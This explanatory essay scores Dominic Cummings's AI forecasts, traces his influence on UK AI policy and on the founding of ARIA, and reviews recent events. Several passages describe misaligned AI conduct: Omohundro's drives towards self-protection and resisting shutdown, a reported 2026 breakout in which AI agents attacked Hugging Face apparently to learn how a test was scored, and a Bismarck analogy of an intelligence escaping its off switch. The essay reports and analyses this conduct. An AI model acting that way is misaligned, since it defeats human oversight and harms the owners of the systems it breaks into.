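# Dominic Cummings on artificial general intelligence: his forecasts and his influence on UK policy

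## Who is Dominic Cummings, and what did he say about AI before entering Number 10?

Dominic Cummings, born in Durham in 1971, is a British political strategist. He advised the Conservative politician Michael Gove from 2007 to 2014, spending the last three years in the Department for Education, which Gove ran. In 2015 and 2016 he directed Vote Leave, the campaign that won the referendum on leaving the European Union. He then worked at Number 10, the prime minister's office at 10 Downing Street, as chief adviser to Boris Johnson from July 2019 to November 2020, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Alongside these jobs, he wrote very long essays and blog posts on war, science, education and the management of governments. Artificial intelligence is a recurring subject in them from 2013 onwards.

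Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. Cummings never settled on a definition, and in 2019 he switched between "human level AI", "general intelligence" and machines cleverer than any person. State capacity means a government's practical ability to hire, buy, make decisions and carry them out. Cummings thinks Whitehall (the central ministries and their civil servants) has very little of it.

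Cummings writes about so many subjects that he will be right about something, so his forecasts need a strict test. A forecast with a date can be checked on that date, but a conditional one ("if the trend holds, computers will be 10,000 times more powerful") can be proved wrong only if its condition is met. A forecast that gives only a direction, such as "AI will matter more", deserves little credit unless informed people at the time expected the opposite. Cummings also quotes other people at length, and a prediction he copied from a founder of an AI company is evidence of what he reads more than of his judgement.

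### The 2013 essay

Cummings wrote *Some thoughts on education and political priorities* in August 2013, while he still worked for Gove, and the Guardian published it that October, as Channel 4 (2013) reported. It is about 240 pages long and opens on page 1 with complex systems, whose many parts keep affecting one another, so that small causes can have large effects and nobody can search through every possible outcome.

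Pages 9 and 10 illustrate the point with a salesman who must visit 33 cities. For n cities there are (n−1)!/2 possible round trips, or about 1.3 × 10³⁵ for 33 cities. Cummings wrote that the fastest supercomputer of 2009, checking 1,457 trillion routes a second, would need about 28 trillion years, or twice the age of the universe. Both figures are wrong; the answer is nearly 3 trillion years, about 200 times the age of the universe. The error doesn't affect his point that a politician who believes he has foreseen every countermove is fooling himself.

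Cummings therefore criticised how leaders were educated. He wrote on page 1 that fewer than 10 per cent of each year's school leavers in England had formal training in exponential functions, the bell curve and conditional probability, and that the tiny group who went on to study complex systems had "approximately zero overlap with powerful decision-makers". He proposed an "Odyssean" education, a term he took from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, that would combine mathematics and science with the social sciences and the humanities. On page 2 he called for leaders who understood both Thucydides and statistical modelling, and for training in how to manage complex projects.

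Machine intelligence has a small place in the essay's summary. "Mind and machine" is the fifth of seven fields on page 2, and its goal is quantitative models of the mind and "machine intelligence applications". On page 7, Cummings adds that ideas about the mind have shaped machine intelligence, which is now reshaping those ideas, and that engineers already use machine intelligence to design computers. He also suggests defending against pandemics and bioterrorism with "artificial immune systems", which would generate many varied responses and copy whichever worked, whereas central institutions tend to repeat their mistakes. City Journal's *Boris's Brain* later listed artificial intelligence first among the questions the essay raised, ahead of climate change and China, which overstates the importance of a topic that gets half a line in the list of fields.

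Cummings gave no dates for any of this. The closest he came to a checkable target was solving the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Page 2 lists this as a goal, and page 11 recommends large-scale collaborations to achieve it. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 88 hours. But Cummings had only named a priority, and he did not suggest on those pages that machines would do the collaborating. He was modest about the whole exercise, writing on page 8 that "there is little original here and the original bits are the least valuable."

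### From Sci Foo to causal reasoning

In August 2014, after leaving government, Cummings wrote a post about a visit to Sci Foo, a gathering of scientists and technologists linked to Google. Times Higher Education's *Dominic Cummings' science obsession* (2019) describes Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, as a friend of Cummings, and a reader's comment on the blog Isegoria dates the friendship to that event. The comment also links to Cummings's post, whose title lists machine intelligence, neural networks and autonomous drone swarms along with de-extinction and the search for life on other planets. The title contains no forecast, but it shows that he was interested in AI before 2016, when DeepMind, the London AI company that Google had bought, beat a world champion at the board game Go.

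Cummings later discussed Judea Pearl in a post that he recapped in March 2019. Pearl, a leading scholar of causal reasoning, had written about the limits of deep learning, the method behind DeepMind's Go program. He wanted to know how to build a machine that could ask itself, as people can, what would have happened had it acted otherwise. In an interview that Cummings quoted, Pearl expected that in "maybe 10 years" humans would program conceptual models of reality into machines, and that machines would then form and test their own. Language models have since learned to handle "what if" questions from text without anyone writing such a model for them by hand, so the order of events that Pearl expected already looks wrong.

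### Management as the limit

Cummings's *On the referendum #31* (March 2019) is his fullest statement on AI before he entered Number 10. The post covers drones, nuclear accidents, Chinese planning, government purchasing and AGI. It connects these topics by arguing that governments trying to use a new technology are limited by management and ideas about how to operate it, which are very hard to change quickly.

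Cummings's first example was the tank. After the First World War everyone could see that tanks were possible, but for twenty years the British and French bureaucracies failed to work out how to use them. Germany did better, partly because defeat had forced it to build a new army from scratch. The pattern recurred with precision weapons in the 1970s, when American engineers built the components but a Soviet marshal, Nikolai Ogarkov, thought harder than the Pentagon about what they meant for war.

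His recent example was Project Maven. In 2017 Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, set up a team of six to bring AI into the analysis of drone video. Until then analysts had counted cars and typed the totals into spreadsheets, and a team working round the clock could get through only a fraction of what one drone recorded. None of the six was an AI expert, so they had to find people who were, mostly outside the usual defence contractors, and bring them together with the analysts who would use the software. Pentagon purchases normally take years because each organisation must finish its part before the next begins. Maven's stages ran in parallel, with people labelling more than 150,000 images, developers training algorithms on them, and analysts trying early versions and pointing out what was wrong. The first algorithms reached analysts working against ISIS a little over six months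 after the project began.

Cummings took these facts from an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. He added his own conclusion that, for the Pentagon, "overcoming its own bureaucracy was harder than overcoming enemy action".

Why, then, do such successes not spread? His answer was incentives. Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the atomic bomb, and George Mueller, who ran the Apollo moon programme, practised what Cummings calls systems management. They treated a huge project as a single system, so that parts built by different teams would fit together and somebody would test the whole. The Pentagon then pushed Groves out, and NASA went back to ordinary habits after Mueller left. In Britain, Cummings argued, the state spends about £250 billion a year on procurement and contracts through rules that favour large, well-connected firms, and officials who preside over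 failures still win promotion. People who do well out of a system have no reason to copy the exceptions. (He had made a similar case in 2018 about ARPA, the American defence agency that funded early computing.)

He saw two possible futures. Governments could apply the old lessons to civilian life and get what he called a free lunch, or America and China, afraid of each other, could apply them only to military AI and leave everything else unchanged.

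Cummings's argument works well for using an existing technology but less well for inventing one. All his cases are successes chosen in hindsight, and he does not count the small, free-wheeling teams that failed. As the Bulletin article stressed, Maven could move fast because commercial image recognition already worked. Ten years earlier, the same six people would have found little software worth buying. Elsewhere in the post, Cummings conceded that theoretical and engineering problems were the main constraint on the Manhattan Project. A reader objected in the comments that the principles behind the bomb and the moon landing were known before the projects began, so organisation could speed them up, whereas nobody knew the principles of AGI. Cummings replied to another part of that comment, about the mathematician John von Neumann and preventive war, but not to this objection.

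### Omohundro's drives and the problem of safety

Cummings opened both the post and its section on safety with the same quotation from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro: "rational systems exhibit universal drives towards self-protection, resource acquisition, replication and efficiency". A rational system here is one that chooses the actions that best serve its goal. A system built to forecast the weather, for example, would forecast better with more computers and copies of itself, and could not forecast at all if someone switched it off. It would therefore have a reason to gather computers and resist being switched off, even though nobody gave it either aim and it has no ill will towards anyone. Omohundro called the drives universal because nearly every other goal leads to the same behaviour. He concluded that they would lead systems to act dangerously unless designers explicitly countered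 them, and that existing computer networks would be very vulnerable.

Cummings thought that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, but that an AGI pursuing the wrong goal might eventually take apart everything within reach, on earth and beyond. Once politicians understood this, he expected them to spend a larger share of national income on the problem than the United States spent on defence at the height of the Cold War, which he put at roughly 8 per cent.

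He then faced a dilemma over whether AI research should be secret or open. He said secret, centralised control had a terrible record with nuclear weapons, where the world had escaped accidental war by luck. He also said he would "bet a lot" that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind and its rivals, so any dangerous discovery would leak almost at once. Both points favour open research, in which many outsiders look for flaws. But open systems become safe through trial and error, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had warned that with a machine smarter than its makers "you have to get it right on the first try". Yudkowsky was one of the few people then working on the "alignment problem", or how to keep an AI's goals in line with human ones. Cummings asked whether humanity therefore had no way out, but did not answer.

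Omohundro's warning about vulnerable networks has since gained support. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, found in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. The incident is an example of a goal-directed system taking what it needs from other people's computers, but it falls well short of proving that the drives are universal. Omohundro deserves the credit for the warning.

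The other safety ideas in the post were not new either, and Cummings did not claim they were. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated online in late 2008 whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very fast. Cummings added a practitioner's view of politics. He wrote that technical people greatly overestimate presidents and prime ministers, and wrongly assume that somewhere near the top a group of very clever people with real power must be working on the most dangerous problems.

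### The forecasts in the 2019 post

In the post, Cummings cited a forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who had put the chance of human-level AI at 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050. Cummings thought DeepMind's progress since then made it unlikely that Legg had become more doubtful. Cummings was right about this. In November 2026, Legg provisionally gave "Minimal AGI" a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's "Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot". It is too early to tell whether the forecast itself was right.

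Cummings gave the other side too. Two physicists he rated among the cleverest people he had ever spoken to thought AGI would need dozens of ideas worthy of a Nobel Prize, and would sooner bet on 50 to 80 years than on 20. He declined to choose between the experts, called himself "extremely non-expert but interested", and said that "we may have decades". In 2019 he was more worried about an accident with nuclear or biological weapons, which could happen the next day. (A companion post that year dealt with accidents in laboratories.)

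He also passed on an analysis of the computing power used to train AI systems. Its middle estimate was that within three and a half years developers would be able to afford as much computation as a human brain performs in eighteen years. The estimate assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, which comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ over eighteen years. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The projection for computing power was too high, and AI became highly capable with less of it than the brain comparison implied. Cummings had said he could not judge the technical side, but he disagreed with the analysis about money. It took the Manhattan Project's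 cost, 1 per cent of GDP, as the most America might spend on one experiment. He thought America would spend at least five to eight times that if it were frightened by China taking the lead in research, which has not happened.

Two predictions were plainly his own. The first, and the best forecast in his early writing, was that neural networks would go on beating people at narrow tasks and that "these narrow definitions will widen unpredictably". When he wrote this, neural networks' best-known wins were in games such as Go and StarCraft. He gave no date, but serious people expected progress to plateau, and by 2026 systems built with the same family of methods were writing software and proving theorems.

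The second prediction was that automation would eliminate some low-skilled jobs, such as making coffee and cleaning factories, much faster than economists and politicians expected. Axios (November 2026), in "1m+ missing jobs", reported a finding by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, with AI as a possible cause. Cummings gave no deadline, so his prediction has not strictly failed, but the clearest gap since then has been in white-collar jobs, not the low-skilled ones he named.

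### What he wanted governments to do

Cummings was very interested in execution, but he proposed little on AGI that was concrete enough for a minister to approve. He wanted more resources for "thinking very hard" about the risks of both narrow and general AI. He regretted that Britain had let Google buy DeepMind for what he called trivial money, and he thought having AI research, finance and government all in London would be an advantage if politicians cared about it. He asked how one would build a "Manhattan Project for safe AGI" but didn't propose a design.

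The post ends with the hypothesis that reducing the risks from nuclear weapons, biology, AI and climate change would take several very large changes at roughly the same time. Powerful people would have to adopt different ways of working, a new global institution would have to win the trust that the United Nations lacked, and public opinion would have to overcome the resistance of political insiders. Cummings suggested that only a "weird alliance" of technical people, political renegades and the public could bring about these changes. He said he had a specific project in mind and would write about it separately. He did not propose a British team to test AI models, a budget for one, or a law.

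The post does show how closely he was following OpenAI. It reproduced the company's announcement, from only weeks earlier, of a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, and defended its decision to hold back the full version on safety grounds. On 24 July 2019, the day Johnson became prime minister, Cummings appeared in Downing Street in an OpenAI T-shirt. Hsu (2019), in *Dominic Cummings "de facto chief executive" for UK Prime Minister Boris Johnson*, noted the shirt the same day and called it "great messaging". A week later Leslie (2019), in *What does Dominic Cummings want?*, described a photograph in which the head of the civil service, in a suit, shakes the new prime minister's hand while Cummings, a wiry man one might take for "the IT guy", stands against the wall at the edge. City AM's *Dominic Cummings is behind Number 10's new startup-mindset* also reported the shirt and interpreted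 it as a sign that he meant to run Number 10 like a start-up. Clifford, a technology investor who did not share Cummings's politics, linked to the picture in his newsletter and told readers it should not surprise them.

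## What has he predicted about AGI since leaving office, and was he right?

After leaving Number 10 in November 2020, Cummings started a paid newsletter on Substack. He has written about AGI there several times, usually offering strong opinions but no dated forecasts.

### The 2021 answer

In June 2021 a subscriber asked Cummings about AGI in an online question session. The Irish news site The Journal printed parts of his reply in *Dominic Cummings steps up criticism of Boris Johnson’s suitability for office*. Cummings said that the first country to acquire AGI might be able to "subdue" all the others "and destroy us all". He said it ought to be "a massive focus of government thinking" but was not, despite his efforts in Downing Street. He added that Number 10 would not give anything like it serious attention until Johnson had gone, "at earliest", because Johnson thought focus threatened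 his freedom to do whatever he fancied that day. Cummings did not define AGI, but he evidently meant a technology that could determine who rules whom, rather than just a machine that does office work as well as people do.

The forecast about Johnson is the easiest to score, and Cummings was right. Number 10 did not make AGI a serious priority at any time before Johnson left in September 2022. The nearest thing was a sentence in the National AI Strategy of September 2021, in which the government said it took the long-term risk from AGI seriously, but one sentence does not show that the prime minister was focused on it.

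He deserves only a little credit for this forecast. Hardly any head of government was thinking about AGI in 2021, so the same forecast would have come true for nearly all of them. The words "at earliest" also meant he could not be wrong about Johnson's successors. Rishi Sunak held a global summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. Ough (2026), in *Analogue Andy doesn’t get AI*, attributes Sunak's interest to the release of ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out less than three months after Johnson left office, so nobody can tell whether Johnson would have reacted in the same way.

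The claim about subduing other countries is still open. For it to come true, a country would have to build AGI and be far enough ahead to use it before any rival caught up. Cummings himself bet in 2019 that China and Russia had already hacked DeepMind, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could keep such a lead.

### Bismarck as a misaligned AI

His most developed thought about AI since leaving office is an analogy with Otto von Bismarck, who ran Prussia and then Germany from 1862 to 1890. In the 2023 interview *Dominic Cummings*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him to explain a remark that Bismarck's career was partly a story of intelligence trying to escape all constraints.

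Cummings said the idea came to him while he was studying Bismarck and talking to people about the alignment problem. In his analogy, the politicians and courtiers around Bismarck are like the designers of an AI, trying to hold someone much abler than themselves to their goals. Bismarck defines success as more power, which gives him more room for manoeuvre, so he treats every constraint as an attack and tries to destroy it in advance. When opponents set the intelligence services on him, he takes the services over and uses them to blackmail those opponents into exile or suicide. Eventually people all over Europe are writing letters that amount to "Switch it off", but they have no way to do it.

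Patel objected that somebody did switch it off in the end. Cummings replied, "Well, it's human, so it gets really old." He added that some people who had feared Bismarck grew nostalgic after the Kaiser dismissed him, because he had at least been rational and open to negotiation. Patel then imagined an AI that manages money well in ways its owners don't understand. They shut it down because they don't trust it, and a few years later there is a crash. Cummings agreed that owners might discover too late that the structure it had built was valuable.

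The analogy is good on two points. Bismarck wanted power because it helped him get everything else he wanted, and Omohundro expected machines to seek power for much the same reason. Also, the more a state or company depends on a system, the more it would lose by turning the system off, even if the system did not resist.

Bismarck's career, however, is an example of an off switch that worked. Prussian kings could dismiss their ministers at will. Wilhelm I chose to keep Bismarck for a quarter of a century, but his grandson Wilhelm II dismissed him within two years of taking the throne. Wilhelm I's choice is a warning about persuasion and dependence, whereas many AI researchers fear a system that disables its off switch or copies itself somewhere out of reach, neither of which Bismarck could do. A lone genius is also not much of a guide to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as a group.

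Cummings's example is also selective, like the tanks and moon rockets in his 2019 post. He chose the minister who outwitted everybody, but many clever ministers lost their jobs as soon as a monarch tired of them, and a fair comparison would include them too.

### The missing dates

Cummings gave no known date or probability for AGI in his public posts and interviews from 2022 to 2026, though subscribers may have seen one. Without it, nobody can tell whether he expected AGI too early or too late, or measure his record on the same scale as those of people who published numbers.

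The closest Cummings has come in public to a prediction about AGI is an aside in *People, Ideas, Machines XVI* (Cummings, 2026), a post of 31 May 2026 that is mostly about Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister. In it he calls Westminster insiders NPCs, after the "non-player characters" who fill the background of video games. He wrote that four years of "a serious regime plus AI" would leave more than 95 per cent of them retired or replaced. The prediction has a number and a period, but the four years begin only when a government he considers serious takes office, and he decides who counts as an NPC. Such a government would also be removing these people on purpose, so the outcome would be weak evidence about AI.

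In the same post, Cummings says that in 2015 and 2016 he predicted that Europe would suppress new technology and that Britain would gain huge advantages in AI from leaving the EU. He wrote this account ten years later, and he gives no measure of the advantages. He spends much of the post complaining that British governments have wasted such opportunities, for instance by pushing talented people out of government and into companies like Anthropic. So by his own account, the second half of the prediction has mostly not come true.

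### "AI and power"

Cummings went to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2026 to talk to people in and around the AI companies. He compared it to Moscow in the early 1990s, a place you had to visit to feel what was going on. On the flight home he started a short post, which grew into *AI and power* (Cummings, 2026), a set of working notes he published on 30 October.

Its boldest claim is that in mathematics, physics, computer science and other fields "we have automated the generation of better-than-human ideas". Cummings wrote this after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October.

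Cummings is right about mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave its model. OpenAI classed 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases, and 42 per cent came with a complete computer-checked proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three results and repaired fourteen. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro. "Automated" is also a fair word, although people still chose the questions. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

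The claim about physics and "other domains" goes further than his examples, which are all theorems. Even the one about Yang–Mills theory, which comes from particle physics, is mathematics. A new idea in physics normally also has to pass an experimental test, and Cummings doesn't mention one that has.

In what he called a "Hollywood pitch summary" of his outlook, he also predicted that AI will cause more destruction than the optimists think and that attempts by "the old regimes" to regulate it will probably do more harm than good. He hopes AI will hasten the end of those regimes, because he believes they are driving their countries towards violence and war. He says the full notes also cover what he thinks is more or less likely to happen and what he would try in the White House or at an AI company, but only paying subscribers can read the full post.

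Cummings describes his views as "highly incoherent" and says he sympathises with people who are very hostile to each other. This is candid, and probably common among people who follow AI closely, but it makes his forecasts harder to score. Someone who half agrees with both sides will have written something consistent with either being right.

In 2021 Cummings complained that ministers were ignoring AGI. By 2026 governments were starting to act, and he expected their rules to make matters worse. The two positions are compatible if Whitehall is as incapable as he thinks, but in that case getting ministers to pay attention would not have been enough without rebuilding Whitehall first.

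### Were the experts laughing, and did the newspapers look away?

Two of the post's supporting claims are easier to check. The first is that only weeks earlier, over the summer, many "experts" in politics, the media and universities were still laughing about AI's mistakes and mocking anyone who predicted imminent, history-changing developments. Cummings attributes insults such as "fake", "scam" and "stochastic parrot" to pundits, professors and officials, but doesn't name any of these people in the post.

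Such people certainly existed. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews the forecasts of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025 and by 30 per cent in the first half of 2026. Luu also notes that many sceptics dismiss everyone who says AI isn't fake as a self-interested liar.

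The evidence supports Cummings less well on officials and elected politicians. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government about the Hugging Face attack and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), told another committee later that month that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That answer is vague, but a government that thought the risk was a hoax wouldn't be considering regulation. In October, before Cummings published, MPs heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced a long-term investigation (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI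 security risks*, 2026).

Cummings's second claim is that the press ignored OpenAI's release. He looked at the New York Times, the BBC, the Financial Times and the Times the next day, 7 October, and found "tumbleweed". He contrasted this with the coverage of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which the New York Times put on its front page in June 1993, the day after Wiles announced it.

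He may well be right about those four outlets on that day, but others were quicker. Gonzalez (2026), in *OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs roil the field*, covered the results for the news site Semafor that morning, and the Economist had a story the same day. The New York Times published a long article on 8 October, which The Straits Times reprinted as *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). It opens with the claim that a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics. Cummings published his complaint three weeks after that article came out. It is reasonable to complain about a delay of a day or so, but the delay doesn't show that the main newspapers ignored the story.

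### How he compares with people who gave numbers

These are the main forecasts Cummings has made in public since 2021.

| Date | Claim | Type | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The first country with AGI may be able to subdue all others | Conditional, no date | Open |
| June 2021 | Number 10 will not focus on AGI until Johnson goes, "at earliest" | Conditional, could have failed | Correct, but an easy forecast |
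| May 2026 | A serious government plus AI would replace over 95 per cent of "NPCs" in four years | Conditional, four-year period | Condition not met |
| October 2026 | AI will cause more destruction than optimists think | Direction only | Too vague to score |
| October 2026 | Regulation by existing governments will probably do more harm than good | Direction only | Too early, and hard to test |

By contrast, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have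 done well.

Nearly everyone underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median guess was that AI would not solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty until about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7 per cent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Todd could say how wrong these forecasts were and explain that they had assumed the faster progress that began in 2024 might fade.

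Other bold forecasts can be checked in the same way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described month by month how AI might race towards superintelligence. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised that estimate to about 75 per cent. They helped create the scenario, so their grading is not independent. Still, even though progress was slower than predicted, the scenario is far more informative than a forecast that gives no pace at all.

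Cummings deserves credit for the direction of his forecasts. He told the government to take AGI seriously about a year and a half before ChatGPT, and the experts Todd scored were too cautious. It is harder to say how much of this was his own insight. He opened his October post with a page of quotations from people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom he calls "more right than the experts on AI since long ago". He has been good at choosing whom to believe, and Todd's scoring suggests that this was valuable, since deferring to the usual authorities would have made his forecasts much too slow.

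### Can Number 10 pay attention?

Cummings's 2021 forecast about Johnson came from a broader belief about the job of prime minister. He told Patel that the prime minister's time is the state's most important asset, that it gets spent on one crisis after another in response to the news, and that almost all leading politicians would rather deal with the media than work on important problems. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and his time in office is a new test of that belief.

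For four months the evidence mostly favoured Cummings. Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had done much of the government's work on AI. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that by 22 July the Lords were pressing ministers to say what would happen to AI funding and strategy. Ough, a hostile witness, writes that officials briefed Burnham on AI many times without interesting him, and that Burnham admitted he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in his Cabinet.

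The reorganisation may have moved AI nearer to Number 10, even though AI's old department disappeared, because Narayan attends Cabinet and works from the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the other departments for the prime minister. Burnham also promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain chairs the group of leading economies in 2027.

Then, on Friday 27 November, attackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that they had used AI tools. That Sunday he received a letter from the AI Security Institute, and on Monday 30 November he read parts of it to senior MPs, as the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records. The Institute wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models and that, on the current course, AI's abilities might exceed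 people's ability to oversee and control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham called for "a new conversation about AI" and said that humans had to remain in control.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and said he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind over the weekend. Burnham wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" under which people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report incidents quickly, independent experts check their work, and the public can trust that AI serves good ends. The Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced models and for cyber defence.

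Number 10 can focus on AI, as it has under Sunak and now Burnham. Cummings's account fits the timing better. Burnham had the briefings for months, and AI became urgent for him after an attack on a government department. But he made his G20 promise before the attack, and the warning he read out came from specialists inside the British state, the kind of people Cummings says Whitehall drives away.

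After only five days, it is too early to tell whether this attention will outlast the next crisis. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If Burnham turns them into binding rules, their effects in Britain will provide some early evidence on Cummings's October forecast that regulation by existing governments will do more harm than good.

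## How far is ARIA his creation?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds research too speculative for Britain's other funders. It opened in January 2023, more than two years after Cummings left Number 10. When the Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned him about the plan in March 2021, its chair, Greg Clark, said most people accepted that the proposal was Cummings's. Cummings replied, "This is not in any way my idea," and said he had only suggested what many of the world's best scientists and technologists had been suggesting for decades.

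### What he admired about ARPA

Cummings described his model in a 2018 essay on ARPA and PARC, the laboratory Xerox opened in Palo Alto in 1970. *The World According to Dominic Cummings*, a guide to his writings, ranks the essay among his most informative on management.

The central figure is J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who joined ARPA in 1962. People then usually handed over a stack of punched cards and waited hours for a computer's answer. Licklider wanted everyone to have a machine that responded at once, and a network joining all the machines. ARPA gave him money and let him choose whom to fund. Robert Taylor, who later held the same job, got the first money for the internet's forerunner after a conversation in the director's office. Taylor then went to PARC, where engineers built a personal computer with windows and a mouse.

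Cummings thought this worked because the teams were small, the programme managers could take a chance on people without asking a committee, the vision could take decades to achieve, and there was hardly any paperwork. Licklider also had no fixed target like a moon landing, so researchers had time to look for good problems before solving them. Cummings told MPs that a few hundred million dollars over 15 years had created tens of trillions in value. That is a poor measure of ARPA's return, because private companies did most of the later work and spent far more.

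### From a living room to an Act of Parliament

Cummings says he made a British ARPA a condition of working for Johnson. In his account, Johnson visited him on 21 July 2019, the Sunday before becoming prime minister, and asked for help with Brexit. Cummings set four terms: that Johnson be serious about leaving the EU, double the science budget, create "some ARPA-like entity" and support him in changing how Whitehall worked. Johnson said, "Deal." Only the two of them were in the room, so the story rests on Cummings's word.

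There is good circumstantial evidence that ARIA is Cummings's creation. He praised ARPA's funding of computing in a public post of March 2019, which Wired-Gov quotes. That October the Queen's Speech, which sets out a government's plans, promised an agency modelled on ARPA. Three years before the agency existed and anyone could take credit for it, Naughton (2020), in *Cummings: long on ideas, short on strategy*, reported that Cummings's new colleagues had puzzled over his mantra "Get Brexit done, then Arpa".

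Public records show that the Conservatives put the agency in their manifesto for the December 2019 election and that the March 2020 Budget gave it £800 million. James Phillips, a neuroscientist whom Cummings recruited to Number 10, says in Statecraft's *How to Build the British ARPA* that the manifesto gave him and his colleagues an answer whenever officials objected that the plan was risky. They could say that the country had voted for "high-risk, high-reward" research. Phillips also repeats the story of the four terms, but he joined in April 2020 and presumably heard it from Cummings.

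Cummings told the committee that science funding was his main work in January 2020, until Covid took over. Phillips, who is an ally but was there for the later stages, remembers twice-weekly meetings in the Cabinet Room with Cummings, the government's chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance, and the head of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research. Cummings, the only source for this part of the story, said that in September or October 2020 the Treasury suddenly tried to set up the agency without an Act, fearing that every other public body would want the same freedoms. Clark, unimpressed by the delay, told Cummings that the agency seemed to have "the gestation period of an elephant".

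Cummings left in November 2020. Kwasi Kwarteng, the business secretary, announced ARIA in February 2021 and published the Bill in March. Parliament passed the Act in February 2022, and ARIA opened in January 2023, when Sunak was prime minister.

Britain had talked about an ARPA for decades without creating one, so ARIA probably wouldn't exist if Cummings had not pushed for it from Number 10. But it survived his departure because other people wanted it too. Phillips spent three years helping to set it up, and Vallance later joined its board and then became Labour's science minister.

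### What he asked for and what he got

Cummings gave the committee an unusually full specification.

| Subject | His request in March 2021 | What the Act and the agency delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | No minister anywhere near spending decisions | Ministers appoint the chair and can close ARIA after ten years, but do not choose programmes |
| Procurement and approvals | Freedom from Whitehall's purchasing rules and Treasury business cases | An exemption from public procurement law, and one business case for the whole agency |
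| Leadership | A director with scientific taste and at most four trustees | A chief executive and a chair, with a board that has a non-executive majority |
| Budget | £800 million to begin with, and perhaps £3–5 billion a year later | £800 million to begin with, and now £1 billion over five years |
| Place in the system | Outside UKRI, with no laboratories of its own | As he asked |
| Time | Up to ten years for one person's vision | Programmes of three to five years by default |

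Cummings came closest to getting what he wanted on ARIA's independence, though he had not expected to. At a hearing on the Bill, Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, thought it would let the government take control at any time. Cummings agreed that the Bill contained too many restrictions and said he was not confident about how ARIA would work out. Kwarteng told the same hearing that ministers needed some power to intervene because they had to answer to Parliament for public money.

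ARIA has been freer in practice than the Bill's critics feared. In September 2025 Kit Malthouse, a former minister, pressed ARIA's leaders about its funding at the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Public bodies often get their budget in instalments, and officials use each one to ask questions. Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, said the agency explained what its money was for but needed no further approval, because "the case is made once". Phillips calls that business case "essentially" empty, since it leaves the number of programmes and the hiring to ARIA. Clifford said the secretary of state had robustly defended ARIA's independence when a programme on cooling the climate caused a backlash.

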